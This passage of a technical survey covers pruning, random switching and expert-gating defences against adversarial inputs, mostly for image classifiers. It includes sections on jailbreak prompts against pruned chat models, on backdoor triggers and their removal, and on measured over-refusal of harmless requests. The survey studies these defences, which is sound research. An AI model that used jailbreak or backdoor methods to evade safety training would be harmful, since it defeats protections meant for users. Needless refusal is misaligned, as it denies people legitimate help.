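| 87.5% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 25.8% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 62.7% | 15.8% |

Mild pruning leaves robust accuracy about the same or slightly higher. The largest gain, 2.9 points, is hard to distinguish from chance. Merkle and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but they attacked only 256 images, so the gain amounts to about eight images per network. They also used very small perturbation bounds. At the usual bound of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network scores close to zero with or without pruning.

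The loss from heavy pruning is much clearer. With 93.75% of its weights removed, the network classified clean images as well as before, but its accuracy at the larger bound fell by more than half. The removed weights evidently contributed to robustness, even though ordinary classification didn't need them. One exception was an attack that limits the overall size of the alteration instead of the largest change to any pixel value. Against that attack, networks with whole filters removed often did better than the full network, even at high sparsity. Merkle and colleagues could not explain this.

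The toy model goes wrong because it can classify well with a single surviving weight, which a real network cannot do. To be robust, a real network must give the same answer throughout a region around each image. That requires a more complicated boundary between classes than classifying the image alone correctly, and a complicated boundary needs many weights.

### HYDRA: choosing weights by their effect on robustness

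If small weights can matter for robustness, size is a poor guide to what to remove. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let adversarial training decide instead. They look for a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, that solves

min over m of the average of L_adv(θ × m), with at most k ones in m,

where θ stands for the trained weights and L_adv is the loss on adversarial inputs generated with PGD. A network with 15 million weights has far too many possible masks to try, and gradient descent can't adjust an entry that is either zero or one. HYDRA therefore gives each weight an adjustable importance score and works as follows:

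1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give each weight a starting score proportional to the weight itself, scaled separately for each layer.
3. Run adversarial inputs through the network using only the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value. Compute the gradient of the loss and use it to update all the scores, including those of the weights left out. The weights themselves do not change.
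4. After 20 passes through the training data, permanently remove the weights with the smallest scores.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

Step 3 lets a removed weight return. Suppose three weights have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the network may keep two. The third weight is removed and has no effect on the output, but its score still receives a gradient. If using the weight would lower the loss, its score grows until it passes 0.5 and the weight replaces the second one. The final mask keeps some weights with small magnitudes and drops some with large ones.

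The starting scores in step 2 were essential. With random ones, HYDRA did worse than simply pruning the smallest weights at 90% and 95% sparsity.

The main results are for a VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15.3 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | Pruning by size | Sparse network trained from scratch |
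|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% / 51.9% | 82.7% / 51.9% | – |
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

This is an impressive way to compress a robust network. A network with about 153,000 weights keeps four fifths of the robust accuracy of one a hundred times larger. The last column suggests that the large network is needed during training, even if a much smaller one is enough afterwards. But in every row the pruned network is less robust than the full one and less accurate on clean images.

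The pattern was the same under AutoAttack, with robust accuracy of 48.3% for the full network and 44.8% for the one with 95% of its weights removed. The drop from PGD to AutoAttack was similar for both, so there is no sign that pruning masks gradients. Pruning reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Removing 95% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered its robust accuracy from 32.0% to 21.4% at a bound of 4/255, and its clean accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1%.

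### Keeping robustness and adding it

HYDRA is evidence that pruning can preserve most of a network's robustness, but papers on pruning don't always distinguish preserving robustness from adding to it. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 methods designed to produce networks that are both sparse and robust. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, often on just a few selected networks. Piras and colleagues obtained working code for 11 methods, pruned networks to common levels of sparsity, and ran AutoAttack on all of them with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

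The benchmark also includes the full networks from which five of the methods start, so the effect of pruning can be checked directly. On CIFAR-10, the pruned and fine-tuned network was less robust than the full network it came from in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was HYDRA on a VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, which gained one point. For example, HARP, one of the best methods in the benchmark, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.3% to 83.4% at 90% sparsity but lowered its robust accuracy from 49.5% to 45.4%.

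Pruning did better on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. HARP raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% at 95% sparsity. Piras and colleagues had trouble training several methods on these images, so they drew their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues had also seen a gain on SVHN, from 60.1% to 62.8% with a different network at 90% sparsity, though only under PGD.

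Sehwag and colleagues also used training methods that make it possible to prove that no perturbation within the bound changes the network's answer, so weak attacks can't explain the few gains measured this way. For one small network on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 2/255, the share of images with such a proof rose from 45.5% to 47.0% after HYDRA removed 90% of the weights. Removing the smallest weights instead gave 46.9%, so the choice of weights hardly mattered. The extra training may have mattered more, because HYDRA's standard schedule trains the full network for 100 passes through the data, then adds 20 to choose which weights to remove and 100 for fine-tuning. A fair test would give the full network the same extra 120 passes.

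Common testing also changed the order of some methods. The table takes four methods, which three papers introduced, and compares the robust accuracies that those papers reported for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all measured with PGD, with the AutoAttack results of Piras and colleagues:

| Method | Original paper, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| TwinRep | 49.3% | 42.9% |
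| RobustBird | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| RADMM | 47.0% | 43.7% |

TwinRep falls from second place to last and RADMM rises from last to second, but these changes are weak evidence about which method is better. The last three methods are within a point of each other, RADMM's original figure is for a slightly sparser network, and TwinRep was the best method in the benchmark for removing whole filters. The more reliable finding is that the published figures were three to six points too high. Most of that excess probably reflects the difference between PGD and AutoAttack, since Sehwag and colleagues found a gap of 3.6 points between the two attacks for an unpruned network too.

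The ranking also depends on the perturbation bound. In a comparison of three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird against those near 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

Elaborate pruning methods often did no better than a simple one. Piras and colleagues removed the smallest weights, using a simple formula to set a different sparsity for each layer. At 99% sparsity, this raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 30.0% to 37.0%, better than five of the ten specialised methods.

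### When choosing the mask is itself a form of training

One experiment by Sehwag and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They took a VGG-16 with only ordinary training, which had a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 0%. They used HYDRA's adversarial loss to search for a mask that removed half of the weights, and did not fine-tune the rest. Robust accuracy under PGD rose to 43.5%, not far below the adversarially trained network's 51.9%.

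The search produced this robustness only by removing parts of the network, but it used adversarial inputs to choose among millions of on-off settings, so it was adversarial training applied to the settings instead of the weights. Earlier researchers had found masks that turn a network with random, untrained weights into an accurate classifier, which shows how much can be learned by choosing a mask alone. Merkle and colleagues also removed half of an ordinary network's weights by size, without using adversarial inputs, and robust accuracy barely changed.

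In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (August 2026) report large gains without adversarial inputs. They designed their method for networks that must cope with new kinds of images. They train a network on pictures in several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and then compare how each style's loss would change each weight. The method tends to keep a weight if its gradients for different styles have the same sign, because the weight then probably serves all of them, and to remove it if the signs conflict. The weights stay fixed, as in HYDRA's mask search.

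Sazdar and colleagues removed 80% of the weights of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. On PACS, a set of pictures in seven classes and four styles, the results for the styles used in training were:

| PGD bound | Full network | 80% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% |

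On images in a style the network had not seen in training, pruning no longer helped at 8/255, where accuracy was 4.4% for the full network and 4.1% for the pruned one. On a second dataset, OfficeHome, pruning raised accuracy at 2/255 from 19.1% to 34.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 78.3%.

Sazdar and colleagues measured these gains using only weak attacks: FGSM, and PGD with five or ten steps. The undefended network kept 5.7% accuracy at 8/255, where a thorough attack normally reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so the attack probably missed some adversarial inputs. It may have missed more on the pruned network. The search for the mask continues to lower the classification loss, which could make the network more confident, and Croce and Hein showed that extreme confidence shrinks the gradients PGD follows. Testing with AutoAttack would settle much of this. Sazdar and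 colleagues also did not attack networks pruned by other rules, so it is unclear whether comparing styles contributes to the effect.

### Fixed random masks

Two related defences remove units at random before training begins. In *Random Mask* (2020), Luo, Cai and colleagues set random positions in the feature maps of a convolutional network to zero and kept them at zero throughout training and use. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019), by much the same group, describes units that always output a constant. A convolutional filter normally responds to the same pattern everywhere in an image. Disabling scattered positions in its output makes fine texture harder to detect, and the researchers argued that the network then has to rely more on shape, which small perturbations disturb less.

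Both papers report excellent results without adversarial training, but mainly against black-box attacks, especially those transferred from other networks. Testing with such attacks can make a network look far more robust than it is, as happened with the network of Mądry and colleagues. Removing parts of a network at random makes it differ from the one the attacker uses to prepare the images, which is enough to weaken transfer. It offers no such protection against an attacker who has the network itself, because the mask is fixed, unlike the random choices in stochastic activation pruning, and gradients still pass through the parts that remain. Luo and colleagues also observed that the images that fooled their masked networks often fooled people. That would be a real improvement if it held under strong white-box attacks, but it is a weaker claim than a robust accuracy figure at a stated perturbation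 bound.

### Pruning language models against jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts are worded to get around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) asked whether pruning makes such prompts less effective. They pruned three chat models with seven billion weights each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives and removes the weights with the lowest products. They removed individual weights from the attention layers, not whole attention heads, and did not fine-tune the models afterwards.

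Researchers wrote 225 harmful requests and put each into ten jailbreak templates, such as role-playing scenarios. Removing 20% of the attention weights raised LLaMA-2's refusals by an average of 8.5% and hardly changed its scores on most standard tests. Removing 30% made it refuse less often than the original model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which had refused least before pruning, did not improve. Pruning therefore seems to have strengthened existing safety training rather than replaced it.

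Hasan and colleagues found that the pruned LLaMA-2 directed more attention to the harmful request and less to the story around it. It also assigned the templates a lower probability than the original model did. The researchers suggest that pruning works like methods that prevent overfitting.

However, the templates were fixed, and nobody adapted them to the pruned models. The test therefore resembles a transfer attack, and any change to a model might stop some prompts from working. Hasan and colleagues did try one automated attack, GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for text to add to a request. It succeeded on four of ten requests against the original LLaMA-2. After they removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the weights, it succeeded on five, four, none and four. They consider the result at 30% statistically significant, but with ten requests and four comparisons it could easily be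 chance, particularly as the effect is gone at 40%. On another set of harmful requests placed in the same templates, the original LLaMA-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the best pruned version refused seven more.

Later results suggest that what one removes matters more than how much. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports on small language models with whole layers removed. The share of unsafe requests they refused fell in every model family tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. Further training could restore refusals, but only if it included safety examples. One model trained with safety examples again refused nearly all unsafe requests, but also refused about half of the harmless ones. When the training left out safety examples, the same model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

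Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, target harmful behaviour directly. They collect safe and unsafe answers from the model itself, compute a score like Wanda's for each set, and remove the weights that matter much more for the unsafe answers. They do this in small steps and recompute the scores as they go. For a Mistral model with seven billion weights, removing about 3% of them had these effects:

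| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 22.8% | 1.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 22.7% | 46.0% |
| Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 | 8.07 | 7.13 |

Si and colleagues also report that jailbreak attacks succeeded less often. But the pruned model refuses nearly half of the harmless requests in the test, so part of the improvement comes from refusing more requests in general. Refusals of harmless requests rose less in two larger Mistral models, by about eight percentage points.

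Safety training can depend on a small part of a model. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of neurons badly weakened a model's refusals but did little harm to its other abilities. The paper's own method repeatedly removes such neurons and retrains the model to refuse without them. The protection comes from what the model relearns, as refusal comes to depend on more of the network.

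### Triggers planted during training

Permanent removal is better justified as a defense against backdoors, a different threat in which the attacker interferes with training, for example by adding images that carry a small pattern and a false label. The finished network classifies ordinary images correctly, but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern, called the trigger, appears. The defender has the network and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger.

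Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based *Fine-Pruning* on the observation that a network often responds to the trigger using neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate. The defender runs clean images through the network, measures each neuron's average activation, and removes the least active neurons until clean accuracy starts to fall. This can disable the trigger even if the defender has never seen it.

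An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the trigger depends on the same neurons as the ordinary task. Removing dormant neurons then leaves the backdoor in place. Liu and colleagues constructed such an attack and added fine-tuning on clean images as a second step after pruning. Fine-tuning changes the neurons that the ordinary task uses, which is where the pruning-aware attacker has put the backdoor. Pruning is still needed for backdoors in dormant neurons, because clean images barely activate those neurons and fine-tuning therefore hardly changes them. In the best case, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

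Average activation is still a crude sign of a backdoor. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked for neurons that are unusually sensitive instead. They found that slightly changing the neurons' weights in the most harmful direction makes a backdoored network collapse much sooner than a clean one, and that it then tends to give the attacker's chosen answer even for images without the trigger. Their method gives each neuron a multiplier between 0 and 1 and solves, in simplified form,

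min over m of [ α × L(m) + (1 − α) × max over δ of L(m + δ) ],

where m is the list of multipliers, δ is a small change to each of them, L is the loss on clean images and α balances the two parts. The first part keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the multipliers of neurons that could do a lot of damage if disturbed, and the method finally removes the neurons with the lowest ones. This is the nested search of adversarial training, with the perturbation applied to neurons instead of pixels. Wu and Wang report that it removed the backdoors they tested without an obvious loss of clean accuracy, using as little as 1% of the clean training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 500 images.

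Removal suits this problem because the harmful behaviour can come from units that the normal task doesn't need. In the toy model, a backdoor would be an extra feature that is always zero on clean inputs and outweighs all the others when the attacker switches it on. Deleting that feature would not reduce clean accuracy, whereas deleting 95% of the weak features reduced it by almost five points, because they carried information about the label.

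The order of events also favours a defender against backdoors, because the trigger is fixed once training ends and an attacker who guessed wrong about the pruning method can't revise it. With adversarial inputs, the attacker acts after pruning and can compute a new perturbation for the pruned network.

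## Switching between blocks, layers and experts

Some defences keep several versions of a network's larger parts, or several points where it can stop, and choose which parts run for each input rather than removing any permanently. If the choice is random, the attacker doesn't know which parts will process the image. Basing the choice on the input can save computation or send the image to a part suited to it, but the attacker can then try to influence the choice.

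### Hierarchical random switching

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) bases a defence on its finding that separately trained networks have different weak spots. Hierarchical random switching (HRS) divides a network into blocks of consecutive layers and stores several versions of each block, with the same structure but different weights. For every input, a random switch in each block picks the version that runs. Three blocks with five versions each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible networks. Only one runs at a time, so classifying an image takes about as much computation as with a single ordinary network, but the defender has to store five times as many weights.

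The versions must work in any combination, so HRS trains them from the bottom up:

1. Train five complete networks from different random starting weights. Keep and freeze the first block of each, and discard the rest.
2. Put a new second and third block on top of the frozen first blocks, and train them while the switch keeps changing the first block at random. Keep the second block. Do this five times.
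3. Train five third blocks in the same way, on top of random combinations of the frozen blocks.

This takes 15 training runs instead of 125, and each later block learns to work with every version of the blocks before it.

Unlike stochastic activation pruning (SAP), HRS has no single original network whose gradients an attacker could use. But its networks overlap. In the example, each of the 125 networks shares at least one block version with 60 others.

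### Robustness gained per point of accuracy lost

Most defences can be made stronger at the cost of clean accuracy, which makes them hard to compare. The designers of HRS therefore proposed a defence efficiency score:

score = Δd / Δt,

where Δd is the increase in the share of attacks that fail and Δt is the loss of clean accuracy. If a defence stops 30% more attacks and costs two points of accuracy, it scores 15. In practice they add 0.002 to Δt, so that a loss close to zero does not produce an enormous or negative score.

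They tested HRS on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, using two switching blocks with up to 30 versions each, which gives 900 possible networks. The last column averages over PGD attacks with several perturbation bounds:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD attacks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 29.2% |
| SAP | 79.2% | 29.4% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.0% | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.0% | 39.9% |
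| HRS, 10 × 10 versions | 78.9% | 61.0% |
| HRS, 30 × 30 versions | 78.7% | 69.7% |

At a bound of 8/255, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time against HRS and 100% against the other random defences. The mean efficiency score under PGD, over many settings of each defence, was 35.4 for HRS, 7.4 for adversarial training, 6.2 for Gaussian noise and 0.8 for dropout. But on the handwritten digits of MNIST, Gaussian noise scored higher than HRS (82.8 versus 74.9) under a version of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss (CW-PGD).

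The score is unreliable when the loss of accuracy is tiny. The paper gives no score for SAP, but in the table SAP stops 0.22 points more attacks and loses 0.01 points of accuracy. Without the added 0.002, SAP would score 22, three times as much as adversarial training, even though it stops almost no additional attacks. The largest HRS network loses only 0.48 points of accuracy, and the paper lists a deviation of 0.23 points for its accuracy, so its score is also very uncertain.

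A test with five versions per block shows how the trade-off changes as the number of networks grows. The attack is CW-PGD with a bound of 8/255:

| Blocks | Possible networks | Clean accuracy | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 78.8% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 74.9% | 65.9% |

If the attack always succeeds on the undefended network, the version with 125 networks lowers the attack's success rate by 34.1 percentage points and accuracy by about 4.3 points. This gives it a score of about 8, close to the 6.6 that adversarial training averaged under the same attack.

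### How strong the attacks on HRS were

HRS was tested against FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and CW-PGD. Each attack was run in three ways: directly on the switching network, with gradients averaged over ten random draws, and on a single fixed choice of versions. Averaging helped the attacker only slightly, and using more than ten draws brought no further gain. Attacks on a fixed choice worked less well than direct ones, which supports the claim that the networks formed by different choices have different weak spots.

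All these attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce a particular wrong answer. If an attack turned a cat into a frog when the goal was a truck, it counted as a failure. The share of failed attacks is therefore higher than robust accuracy would be and isn't comparable with the figures on RobustBench. The PGD attacks also took steps of size 0.1. If that is on the same scale as the bound of 0.031, every step overshoots the allowed range, and the attack can only jump between the edges of that range.

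A deeper problem is that an attack can fail even when it follows the correct averaged gradient, as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed. The averaged gradient is correct in HRS, unlike in SAP, because the random choice doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a defender tosses a coin between networks A and B, and the attacker may move an image by a total distance of 1. A makes a mistake if the image moves 0.8 to the east, and B if it moves 0.8 to the north. Moving the image 1 to the east fools A, so the defence fails half the time. The averaged gradient points north-east, and following it moves the image only 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither network and would make the defence appear perfectly robust.

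Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works through the networks one at a time. For each, it finds the direction to the nearest wrong answer and adjusts the perturbation to include it, unless this would make the defence more accurate on average. They tested ARC on a defence that chooses randomly between two whole networks, trained with the method from *Randomization matters*. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy was 61.1% under PGD with averaging but 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network scored 45.7% under PGD, so the random defence was probably less robust than the single network. The results were similar for five architectures and four image datasets.

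They also tried choosing at random among three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations computed on the others. Even so, ARC reduced the mixture's accuracy to 14.9%, compared with 43.4% under PGD with averaging.

There seems to be no published re-evaluation of HRS, but these results are a reason to doubt its reported figures. Its designers presented the large differences between its networks' gradients as a strength, and such differences make gradient averaging fail. An attack like ARC could not go through all 900 networks at every step, but it could go through a random sample.

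HRS also made it harder to reprogram a network, an attack in which the attacker applies a learned transformation to the input to make the network do a different task. Reprogramming made the undefended CIFAR-10 network classify handwritten digits with up to 95% accuracy, and HRS reduced this considerably. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) objects that the test covered only white-box attackers, which it describes as unrealistic.

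Later designs often combine switching with other defenses. *AdvMS* (2020) adds adversarial training to random switching between models, and reports that the combination works better against PGD than either method alone. *Ensemble-in-One* (2021) trains a network with many random paths so that the paths have different weaknesses, then extracts a single network from it. If the extracted network is fixed, standard white-box attacks can test it without averaging over random choices.

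### Early exits

In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) let the input determine how much of the network runs. They added small classifiers, called exits, at several depths. An image leaves at the first exit that is confident enough, and the remaining layers don't run. The measure of confidence is the entropy of the exit's class probabilities p:

entropy = −(sum over classes of p × ln p).

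The entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one class and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. In their ResNet-38, the limits for the six early exits rise from 0.32 to 1.35. If the first exit gives one class 95% and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.31, which is below the limit, so the image leaves there. At 90% the entropy is 0.54, and if it stays at that level, the image continues to the fourth exit, where the limit is 0.83.

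An attack computed on the final exit may be useless if the image leaves earlier, and an attack on an early exit may fail if the image continues. Hu and colleagues therefore used three forms of PGD. One raises the loss at a single exit. Another raises the average loss over all the exits. The last, called max-average, computes a perturbation for each exit separately and keeps the one that raises the average loss most. With seven exits this makes nine attacks, and they took the lowest of the nine accuracies as the network's robust accuracy. They also used these attacks for adversarial training. The results for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 were:

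| ResNet-38 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exit, adversarial training | 83.6% | 42.3% | – |
| Seven exits, ordinary training | 92.4% | 0.01% | 63.0% |
| Seven exits, trained against attacks on the final exit | 83.7% | 5.6% | 39.2% |
| Seven exits, trained against average attacks | 82.4% | 40.5% | 28.4% |
| Seven exits, trained against max-average attacks | 83.8% | 43.3% | 27.2% |

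The third row shows why an attacker must consider every exit. The network in that row kept 42.7% accuracy when the attack targeted the final exit, about as much as the ordinary adversarially trained network, but only 5.6% when the attack targeted the second exit.

With the best training, early exits save more than a quarter of the computation at about the same robustness. Robust accuracy rose by only one point, and by just 0.07 points for a second architecture, MobileNetV2, where the saving was 30%. For the ResNet-38 under one-step FGSM, it fell slightly. The exits themselves are not a source of robustness, since they gave none without adversarial training (second row).

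The robust accuracies are probably too high. An attacker could try all nine attacks on each image and use whichever worked, which would lower accuracy below that under the strongest single attack. None of the nine is designed to exploit the exit rule. A better attack would choose an exit, make it give a wrong answer with high confidence, and keep confidence at the earlier exits too low for them to answer. An attacker could also target the savings in computation instead of the answer, by making images so ambiguous that every layer has to run.

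### Skipping layers

Some networks let an input skip individual layers and continue to the end. Hu and colleagues mention that this could be combined with their early exits to save computation, but they left it for future work. Layer skipping can therefore be used alongside a defence, but there is little evidence that it protects a network by itself. As with early exits, an attacker can influence any skipping rule that depends on the input.

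Random selection of layers has had some apparent success. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports 70.9% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used one sampled network. Accuracy fell to 65.3% with five sampled networks and 60.9% with ten, so it might well have fallen further with more. The attack also appears to have been weak, since even an undefended network kept 36.4% accuracy.

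### Divided We Fall: nine networks and a gate

A mixture of experts consists of several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output. A hard gate runs only one or a few experts, while a soft gate runs all of them and takes a weighted average of their outputs, so it can reduce an expert's influence without switching it off.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, combined nine ResNet-18 networks with a soft gate. They trained one expert on clean images, four on FGSM images with random perturbation bounds, and four on PGD images with a random number of steps. The gate is a small network that looks at the image and outputs nine weights that add up to 1. The final class scores are

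y = w₁(x) × f₁(x) + … + w₉(x) × f₉(x),

where fᵢ(x) are the scores from expert i and wᵢ(x) is its weight. They then trained the gate and all the experts together on equal numbers of clean, FGSM and PGD images. These are their CIFAR-10 results with a bound of 8/255 and 100 steps of PGD from three starting points. SoE and ADVMoE are earlier defences with several experts:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD |
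|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.4% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with PGD | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| ADVMoE | 88.3% | 42.5% |
| SoE | 81.7% | 62.0% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.2% | 64.2% |

On SVHN, it had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a robust accuracy of 63.7%.

The attacks were white-box and computed gradients through the gate and all nine experts, but they must have been weak, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 37.1% accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps of PGD with the same bound and step size reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy almost to zero. The adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy of 58.1% is also about nine points higher than the PGD result for such a network in the A3 comparison. On SVHN, ADVMoE's accuracy fell from 42.7% after 50 steps to 8.3% after 100, so the results can depend heavily on the details of the attack.

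Meymani and Razavi-Far also ran what they call an adaptive attack, but it is PGD with 100 steps and one gradient per step. Averaging several gradients at each step would add nothing, because the network isn't random when it classifies. An attack designed for this defence might push the gate towards the expert that was first trained on clean images only, if that expert is still the least robust after joint training. They did not run such an attack, or AutoAttack.

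Even if the gain of about six points over the adversarially trained ResNet-18 is real, it cannot be attributed to the gate, because the mixture also has about nine times as many weights, uses about nine times as much computation per image, and had longer and more varied adversarial training. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that using the same backbone and optimisation settings isolates the effect of the architecture, but they didn't train a single network of similar size on the same mixture of images or try a plain average of the nine experts. They left tests of the separate components for future work because of the resources required.

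### When a single expert beats the gate

Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating these effects in *Robust Experts*. They replaced single blocks or layers of a ResNet with several experts and a hard gate, and tested the networks on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the experts improved robustness little or not at all. With adversarial training, one such replacement near the end of the network improved accuracy under PGD and AutoPGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

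Pavlitska and colleagues then switched the gate off and sent every image to the same expert. In three of five adversarially trained networks, some single experts were more robust than the full network with its gate. The best reached about 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points more than a network without experts. These networks used a training penalty meant to spread the images evenly over the experts, but it left most of them unused. The researchers suggest that a few experts therefore received most of the adversarial training. On clean images, the full network with its gate did better than any single expert.

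In these networks, choosing an expert for each image often reduced robustness, and the benefit came from training. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attack was recomputed for each single expert. If images computed on the full network were reused, the comparison favours the single experts.

### Attacking the choice of expert

An attacker can defeat a model with a hard gate either by fooling the expert that would normally process the image or by getting the gate to send the image to an expert that is easier to fool. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the second risk in *Robust CurveMoE*. Their defence is meant to resist three kinds of attack, each of which limits a different measure of the changes to pixel values: the largest change, the sum of the absolute changes, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

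Training a separate network against each kind would be expensive. Zhang and Wang train only two, with weights θ₁ (against a limit on the sum) and θ₂ (against a limit on the largest change), and connect them by a curve:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂.

Each t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network. Training adjusts only ω to make the networks along the curve resist all three kinds of attack. Four of these networks serve as specialists, one for clean images and one for each kind of attack. Each of the three layers that matter most for robustness gets four experts, taken from the specialists, and a gate that picks one of them. All other layers are shared.

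Under AutoAttack, 18.2% of CIFAR-100 images were still classified correctly against all three kinds of attack, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier single-network defences. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes, the figures were 39.7%, 37.5% and 35.8%.

Zhang and Wang then designed an attack on the gates. It limits the largest change to any pixel value, but steers the image to the experts that specialise in the other limit, on the sum of changes. It raises

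L(chosen expert) + 0.8 × (a term that rewards the gates for choosing that expert).

They varied how specialised the experts could be. With a tolerance of 2, they accepted only networks whose accuracy under their worst kind of attack was within two points of the best on the curve. A tolerance of 10 allowed more one-sided specialists. Both attacks in the table limit the largest change:

| Images | Tolerance | AutoAttack | Attack on the gates |
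|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5% | 15.7% |

The more specialised experts do better under AutoAttack but much worse under the attack on the gates, so Zhang and Wang chose a tolerance of 2.

They don't compare these figures with the earlier defences, which have no gates to attack and scored 18.3% and 17.6% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with the same limit. If the 14.6% is the accuracy of the whole network, Robust CurveMoE is less robust than either of them against this kind of attack. The share of images that survive all three kinds of attack then can't be higher than 14.6% either, so it loses its lead on CIFAR-100.

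## Detecting an altered input by comparing two versions of the network

A defender can also suppress parts of a network to detect altered images. The system runs each image through the original network and through a copy with some activations changed, and treats a disagreement between the two as a sign of tampering. It can flag an altered image without finding the correct answer.

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built such a detector, called AmI, for face recognition. They assumed that a network recognises a real photograph largely by features that people also use, such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial input works through neurons that don't correspond to features a person would recognise. If so, strengthening the neurons tied to facial features and weakening the others should change the network's answer for an adversarial photograph but not for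 an ordinary one.

### Finding the neurons tied to a face's features

AmI protects VGG-Face, a convolutional network that matches a photograph to one of more than 2,500 people. Tao and colleagues looked for neurons tied to the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth, and called these neurons witnesses. For the nose, the search works as follows:

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with noses from other people's photographs. Mark the neurons whose activation changes by more than the median for their layer.
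2. Copy the original nose onto other people's faces. Mark the neurons whose activation stays close to its value for the original photograph, again judged by the median.
3. Keep only the neurons marked both times.

They did this with ten photographs and let the majority decide. Both tests are necessary. A neuron that responds to skin colour may pass the replacement test because it can change when the nose is replaced, while one that never responds to anything will pass the copying test because it always stays the same. AmI raised false alarms on 20.4% of ordinary photographs with only the replacement test, 30.6% with only the copying test, and 9.9% with both.

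The layers of VGG-Face have between 64 and 4,096 neurons each, but every feature had fewer than 20 witnesses in each layer. Small classifiers that used only a feature's witnesses could detect whether a photograph contained the feature. They were right at least 93.5% of the time on one set of photographs and at least 84.5% of the time on a second set showing different people.

### Weakening and strengthening

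AmI changes the activations in the copy without any further training. In each layer, let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations. If a neuron that is not a witness has an activation v above μ, AmI replaces v with

v × e^(−(v − μ)/(100σ)).

It replaces the activation v of every witness with

v × [1.15 + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))],

where min is the lowest activation and β is a setting with a default value of 60.

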